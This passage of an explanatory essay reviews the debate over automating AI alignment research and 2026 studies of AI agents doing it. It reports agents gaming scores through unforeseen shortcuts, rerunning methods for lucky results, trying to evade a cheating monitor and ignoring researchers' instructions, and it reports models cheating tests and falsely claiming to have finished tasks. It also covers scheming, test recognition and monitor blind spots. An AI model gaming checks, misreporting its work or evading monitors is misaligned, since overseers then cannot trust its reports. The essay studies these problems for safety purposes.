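Other researchers objected that Wentworth relied too much on human organisations. Copies of one person would share the same goals, so they would have less reason to compete or shift blame, and a team of copies could work out a good way of cooperating once and reuse it everywhere. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing. He also feared that in a huge tree of workers, only the messages people felt compelled to pass on would reach the top. A worker far down might reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and if the message was persuasive enough, others would pass it up whether or not it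 was true, which would be another case of Goodhart's law even if no one meant to deceive.

The argument is strongest against methods in which each worker sees only a small part of the problem. A laboratory could instead give an indivisible problem to one person, or to one AI system that can take in all of it, and divide only the other problems. The difficulty would then be checking a large piece of work as a whole.

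Wentworth doubted that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he traced the belief to NP, roughly the class of computer science problems whose solutions are easy to verify. People who think mostly about such problems will naturally find checking easy, but most practical problems are different. He later gave the example of choosing a refrigerator. He could not write down a test for which one was best for him, however much computing power he had, because he did not understand his own long-term preferences well enough.

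By June 2024 he thought this question explained most of his disagreements with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he wrote that he expected the ordinary goods in his house to have flaws that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to remove. A badly positioned screen, for example, causes a sore neck hours later, and the user may never connect the two. Manufacturers have little incentive to fix flaws that buyers do not notice.

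Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that Wentworth's refrigerator example shows only that checking is hard. The disputed claim is that checking is *easier* than producing, and Wentworth would hardly find it easier to build a better refrigerator from scratch than to find the faults in the existing one. Shah also argued that the case for delegation does not require checking to be easy. In his scenario, AI progress continues regardless and systems twice as smart as people exist. If they are aligned, their help improves the odds of aligning the next generation. If they are not, more research by humans alone probably would not have saved the situation. Leike had made a similar argument to Mowshowitz.

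Mark Xu, who had worked with Christiano, said that the post misdescribed Christiano's view, and accused Wentworth of going from "some properties are hard to verify" to "all the important ones are". Wentworth answered that one such property was enough for his argument, because if people's survival depends on knowing that a system has that property, and they cannot verify it, then outsourcing the system's alignment fails even if everything else is easy to check. His candidates included whether the system is deceiving people and whether its concept of "human" would still match theirs in new situations. Xu replied that developers can still learn from the kinds of deception they do detect, and can stop or change training in response.

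Shah's point matters most when the aim is to save labour, because a company gains whenever checking takes less work than doing the task. If the company must decide whether to trust a very powerful system, the checks have to be good enough in absolute terms, and Wentworth's point matters most. Wentworth thought Christiano was almost certainly wrong about verification. He still saw a real chance that outsourcing most alignment work would succeed, although he did not expect it to in most cases.

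### Yudkowsky's case and Christiano's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects the plan more completely. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that people cannot check the plans of a system that understands a subject much better than they do. He thought no AI output could be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to verify before using it. He also argued that developers would have to get the first dangerous system right on the first try. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued that an AI system smart enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust with the job.

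Christiano had answered part of this in the 2022 thread. He was not convinced that any system able to help with alignment would already be trying to kill people, and he suspected that this belief came from expecting AI to improve itself explosively before it became good at other research. He guessed that AI had about an even chance of overtaking people at AI research before it overtook them at alignment. He added that Yudkowsky had once expected that getting AI to understand human language would be very hard, which had turned out not to be the main obstacle.

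AI systems have since become useful research assistants without attempting to take over the world, which supports Christiano on the order of events but does not settle whether they can solve the whole problem safely. Christiano listed ways that delegation could fail. People might be unable to recognise progress, some work might have to be done in sequence however many AI researchers were available, or alignment might have no solution. He therefore considered human alignment research about as important as preparing to automate it. He also saw a significant chance that everyone would die because researchers had failed to get AI systems to reveal what they were really thinking. Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* that in November 2026 he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

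### Using the easy parts to reach the hard ones

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Wentworth's shared concern was being called "garbage-in, garbage-out". *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* uses the phrase to mean that people who do not know how to do the research will train a model to repeat their own bad ideas. Joe Carlsmith took the concern seriously in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), but thought developers could improve their chances by automating the work in the right order.

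Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, distinguished judging an output from judging the process that made it. A reviewer can look for mistakes in a paper or ask whether its author is reliable. People trust a calculator on sums they have never done because they know how it works and have seen it get other sums right. Similarly, developers might trust an AI system to do research because it has a good record on tasks they can check and experiments suggest that it remains honest and careful on tasks they cannot.

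Carlsmith expected empirical alignment research to be easier to check than conceptual research. If an AI system reports that a training method reduces deception in small models, another team can repeat the experiment. Software can check a formal proof. Conceptual research includes questions such as whether a plan for controlling a much smarter system overlooks a way the plan could fail. An experiment cannot settle this if the system does not exist yet or if a failed test would be a disaster. In an April 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith said this difference interested him most.

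He proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to make the conceptual work easier to trust. Thousands of AI-run experiments could investigate which methods help people find errors in arguments, whether honesty learned on checkable tasks carries over to others, and how to read a model's reasoning from its internal computations. The weak point is the step from checkable to uncheckable tasks. Experiments can test that step using questions whose known answers are hidden from the reviewers, but the most important conceptual questions have no known answers.

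Commenters on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out that the empirical work also depends on conceptual judgement, because somebody has to decide whether an experiment on a small model is evidence about a much more capable one. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Sam Marks wanted research on finding hidden faults in models to measure its progress with scores that researchers could steadily raise. Richard Ngo objected that great science comes from new ways of describing the world, which nobody can score against the old ones. Marks's approach would make much more of the work checkable, but if Ngo is right, it would miss the most important discoveries.

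Even scores become unreliable when AI systems are trained to raise them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) found that checking coding agents' solutions had become harder than producing them, even though programmers can run tests. Every test captures only part of what the user wants, and training widens the gap between the two.

Carlsmith named three main ways his plan could fail. Developers might not learn to evaluate the research well enough, especially the conceptual part. The AI systems might secretly work against the research, in which case developers would have to prevent this or get good work from them anyway. Or companies might not provide enough time, data, staff and computing power.

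A commenter on the essay also objected that research on making AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can ultimately judge capabilities research by revenue or by the world's output of chips and electricity, and they can usually try again after a failure. They have to judge alignment by human opinion, which may be wrong, and some failures would be permanent. If the objection is correct, alignment research could become much faster every year and still fall further behind capabilities research. More money for automating alignment research would not remove that disadvantage, though companies could still slow their work on capabilities.

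## What AI agents have done with alignment research, and what is still hard to check, 2026

Carlsmith wanted developers to automate empirical alignment research first, because people can check it more easily than conceptual research. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic gave AI agents two empirical alignment problems where software could score every attempt. The agents scored very well on both, but how much this matters for alignment depends on what the scores measured.

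### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, a small-scale version of people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The weak model labelled the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and a model about eight times its size had to learn from those labels to judge replies better than the weak model could.

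The measure of success was performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best score − teacher's score)

The student's best score is the one it reaches after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student's best score is 80%. A method that gets the student to 75% using only the teacher's labels has a PGR of (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75.

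Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, which means the student did almost as well as if it had seen the correct labels. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. They did much better when each began with a different broad research direction, because without these directions they soon settled on the same few ideas.

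The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the researchers were tuning old methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit answers to the scoring system as often as they liked. A fairer test is whether the agents' ideas work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and coding tasks. The top-scoring idea worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. The team then tried an idea with a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The team suspected that their implementation was partly to blame, but also noted that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents started with.

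The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the intended problem. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and when the team blocked some, the agents found others. On mathematics and coding, some shortcuts also worked on harder questions from outside the training set, which researchers normally rely on to expose them. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

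They also reported that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Leike's premise about checking, at least for problems with a numerical score. They do not expect checking to stay this easy if developers train agents only for results, since the agents may then find methods that work but nobody understands. They think the main bottleneck is shifting from having ideas to designing good measures.

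### Ten failures that researchers can already measure

A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that already had public tests, called benchmarks. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small open model.

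An agent read earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Claude, read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by using test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it.

The team measured how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one the method closed on each of three to five benchmarks. The score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

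| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | Share of gap closed by best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | 60% |
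| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert routes to an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims a source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on a benchmark that the agents had not seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The retrained models also did better in almost all the audits with Petri, a tool that invents scenarios and holds conversations to provoke misbehaviour. These results are good signs that the agents changed the models' behaviour and did not just fit the tests. Using several benchmarks mattered, because methods that agents developed against only one did not generalise.

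For comparison, 28 researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods. They had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

However, the agents could see how their ideas performed and improve them, and the researchers could not. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. On deception, Anthropic's summary compares 85% of the gap for the agents with 20% for people, but the 85% averages the best methods from several runs, while the 20% averages all six researchers' ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues see this as support for a division of labour in which people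 choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. They do not treat it as a direct comparison.

The check for damage to a model's other abilities was also weak. It rejected a method only when the loss was too large for chance to explain, and the tests were so short that a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. Instruction-following got worse under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. A company would probably not accept such losses in a product.

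A second monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In most of these cases, an agent had rerun an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. In the others, an agent had tried to get around the rules. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. But the monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may share their blind spots. Chen and colleagues also warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

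The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version, whose wording fits the evidence better, dropped "reliably", added "well-characterized", and changed "preserving general capability" to "largely preserving" it.

The team also tested whether a model could help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used around 2,400 examples and reached 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

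That is a remarkable result for so little data, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Sonnet 5 was working to raise the Petri score itself. In the main experiments, Petri was an independent test. The audit also covered only the ten chosen failures, so the trial does not show whether the two versions would be equally safe in other ways.

### Losing track of the agents

People can misjudge what agents have done even when the work is scored. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, published by the research organisation Arcadia Impact in August 2026, describes three projects. In each, a team of four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard and produced a couple of hundred submissions, in language that became harder to follow as the work went on.

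In one project, a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had done valuable work. Later analysis showed that some had spent part of their time trying to raise their scores in ways that did not help the research. Like Wentworth's client, the researcher did not know that anything had gone wrong. The post suggests that people who already have an impression of a project will ask their AI tools to look for what they expect to find.

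Another project went best because the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately and could no longer use it to measure progress. They designed harder tests for themselves and used them to produce a correct and useful result. The same thing happened when the team ran the project again. In the third project, an AI judge scored an essay on an open-ended question. After about 150 submissions the essay had barely changed, and the agents kept trying to raise the score even when the researchers told them to try something new.

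### Mistakes that people do not notice

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, had already argued in May that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no AI system tried to sabotage it. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan like Leike's, in which each generation of agents helps people decide whether the next is safe enough to join the research. Each round ends in an overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of evidence into a single judgement. In their version, this is an estimate of how likely the new system is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. They worry less about a failed search for a solution, which would be obvious, than about an assessment that convinces everyone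 and is wrong.

Their argument starts from how easily people can judge different tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, while fuzzy tasks lack them and good experts may disagree about them. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. But a fuzzy task is hard to supervise when people are systematically wrong about it.

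Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. Later experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity corrected them. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct a mistake, because they might discover it only after releasing a dangerous system.

Alignment research contains many such tasks. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply, as commenters on Carlsmith's essay had noted. Even work that looks clearly defined involves such judgements. An agent searching for misbehaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous conversation.

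People make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect an AI system's mistakes to be harder to spot. As Wentworth had warned, training for human approval favours errors that people miss. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to read carefully. Their errors are more likely to coincide, because they share training data and often the same underlying model. Eventually the research may depend on arguments that no person can follow.

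Current models misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. But these figures do not show that reviewers are fooled, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. They did not measure whether reviewers miss more mistakes in AI research than in human research, so that part of their case rests on reasoning rather than data. The Arcadia project with the overly satisfied researcher is a small example of the problem they describe.

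### When sound papers do not add up

Ought's judges went wrong because nobody saw all the evidence scattered through a film review. Bowkis and colleagues describe how researchers can reach the wrong conclusion even when all the evidence is available and correct, if they treat pieces of it as independent when they are not.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose a company starts with even odds that its new system is scheming, and ten research papers each halve those odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%.

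Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how training shapes a model's behaviour. After reading them, the company still thinks there is a 20% chance that the theory is false. In that case the papers show nothing and the odds are still even. The probability that the system is scheming is then

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

or about 10%, which is a hundred times higher. A reviewer could check every paper and find no mistake in any of them. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would leave the probability at about 10%. But a study that reduced the doubt about the theory from 20% to 2% would lower it to about 1%.

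In this example the company knows about the shared assumption and can quantify it. Real dependencies may be hidden, or may appear only in groups of three or more papers. They can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it could not becomes unreliable at once.

A company could base its assessment on a few decisive papers, but it would then have to trust whoever chose them. Dividing the assessment into smaller questions does not remove the problem, because experts may disagree about those too, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the new system. Bowkis and colleagues think division is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but whether this is true of alignment research is an open question. They also say that existing scalable oversight methods have no good way to recombine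 probabilities that depend on one another.

They suggest several ways to make progress. Researchers could give agents the records of a finished project whose results appeared after the agents' training, and see whether the agents reach the right conclusion. One team could hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Alignment researchers could also adopt Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that safety engineers already use to map which pieces of evidence depend on which.

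This is the strongest part of their case, and much of it applies to human research too. Human researchers also share assumptions, and a company that banned AI from its safety research would still have to combine its researchers' results. Automation makes combining results harder because it produces more evidence, and more of that evidence comes from the same source.

### Who chooses the measure

Chen and colleagues cite this argument and avoid the hardest tasks in response. They say their kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks fixed in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, determine whether a method works. This corrects their first version, which said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides. The correction matters because fallible people chose the benchmarks, after inspecting about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each.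 They accept that benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that new or rare failures may have no benchmark.

Like Carlsmith, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates empirical from conceptual research in *Three types of automated alignment work*, which helps show which part of the work the agents did. He counts the design of benchmarks and other measures as conceptual, although in practice it is closely tied to experiments and is often the hardest part of them. Agents can improve a method by watching its score, but they have no comparable way to tell whether a new measure is good.

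He does not think speeding up the automation of empirical alignment research is a priority, because it needs much the same abilities as research that makes AI more capable, which companies seem on course to automate anyway. He would rather people worked on specifying what the agents should measure. On this view, Anthropic's agents automated a large part of the empirical work after people had done the conceptual work. The results from the Arcadia agents that designed their own tests suggest that AI can do some of the conceptual work too. But their task was to plant a hidden behaviour that survives further training, and success at that is fairly easy to define.

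Cotton-Barratt's remaining category is direct alignment work, or making a particular system safer, for instance by checking its training data. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 mostly falls into this category. He thinks a system might eventually guide its own training to make itself more aligned. It would have to start out honest with itself and genuinely care about being aligned, and he acknowledges that developers would struggle to be confident of this.

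### Outsiders check a real assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the overall safety of the company's own models. Its section on misalignment rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they do, several of the claims could weaken together, because tests of both capabilities and behaviour are less informative when models recognise them.

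In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

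The two organisations therefore agreed on the conclusion but disagreed about how well the evidence supported it. This disagreement will matter more as models improve, because limited capabilities will stop being a reason for reassurance within the next few generations.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could question the company's reasoning but could not examine the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

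METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which covered the risks of automating AI research. The reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) accompanied that review and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Other researchers did not get the reviewers' greater access, so they can read METR's main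 conclusions but cannot check most of the evidence behind them.
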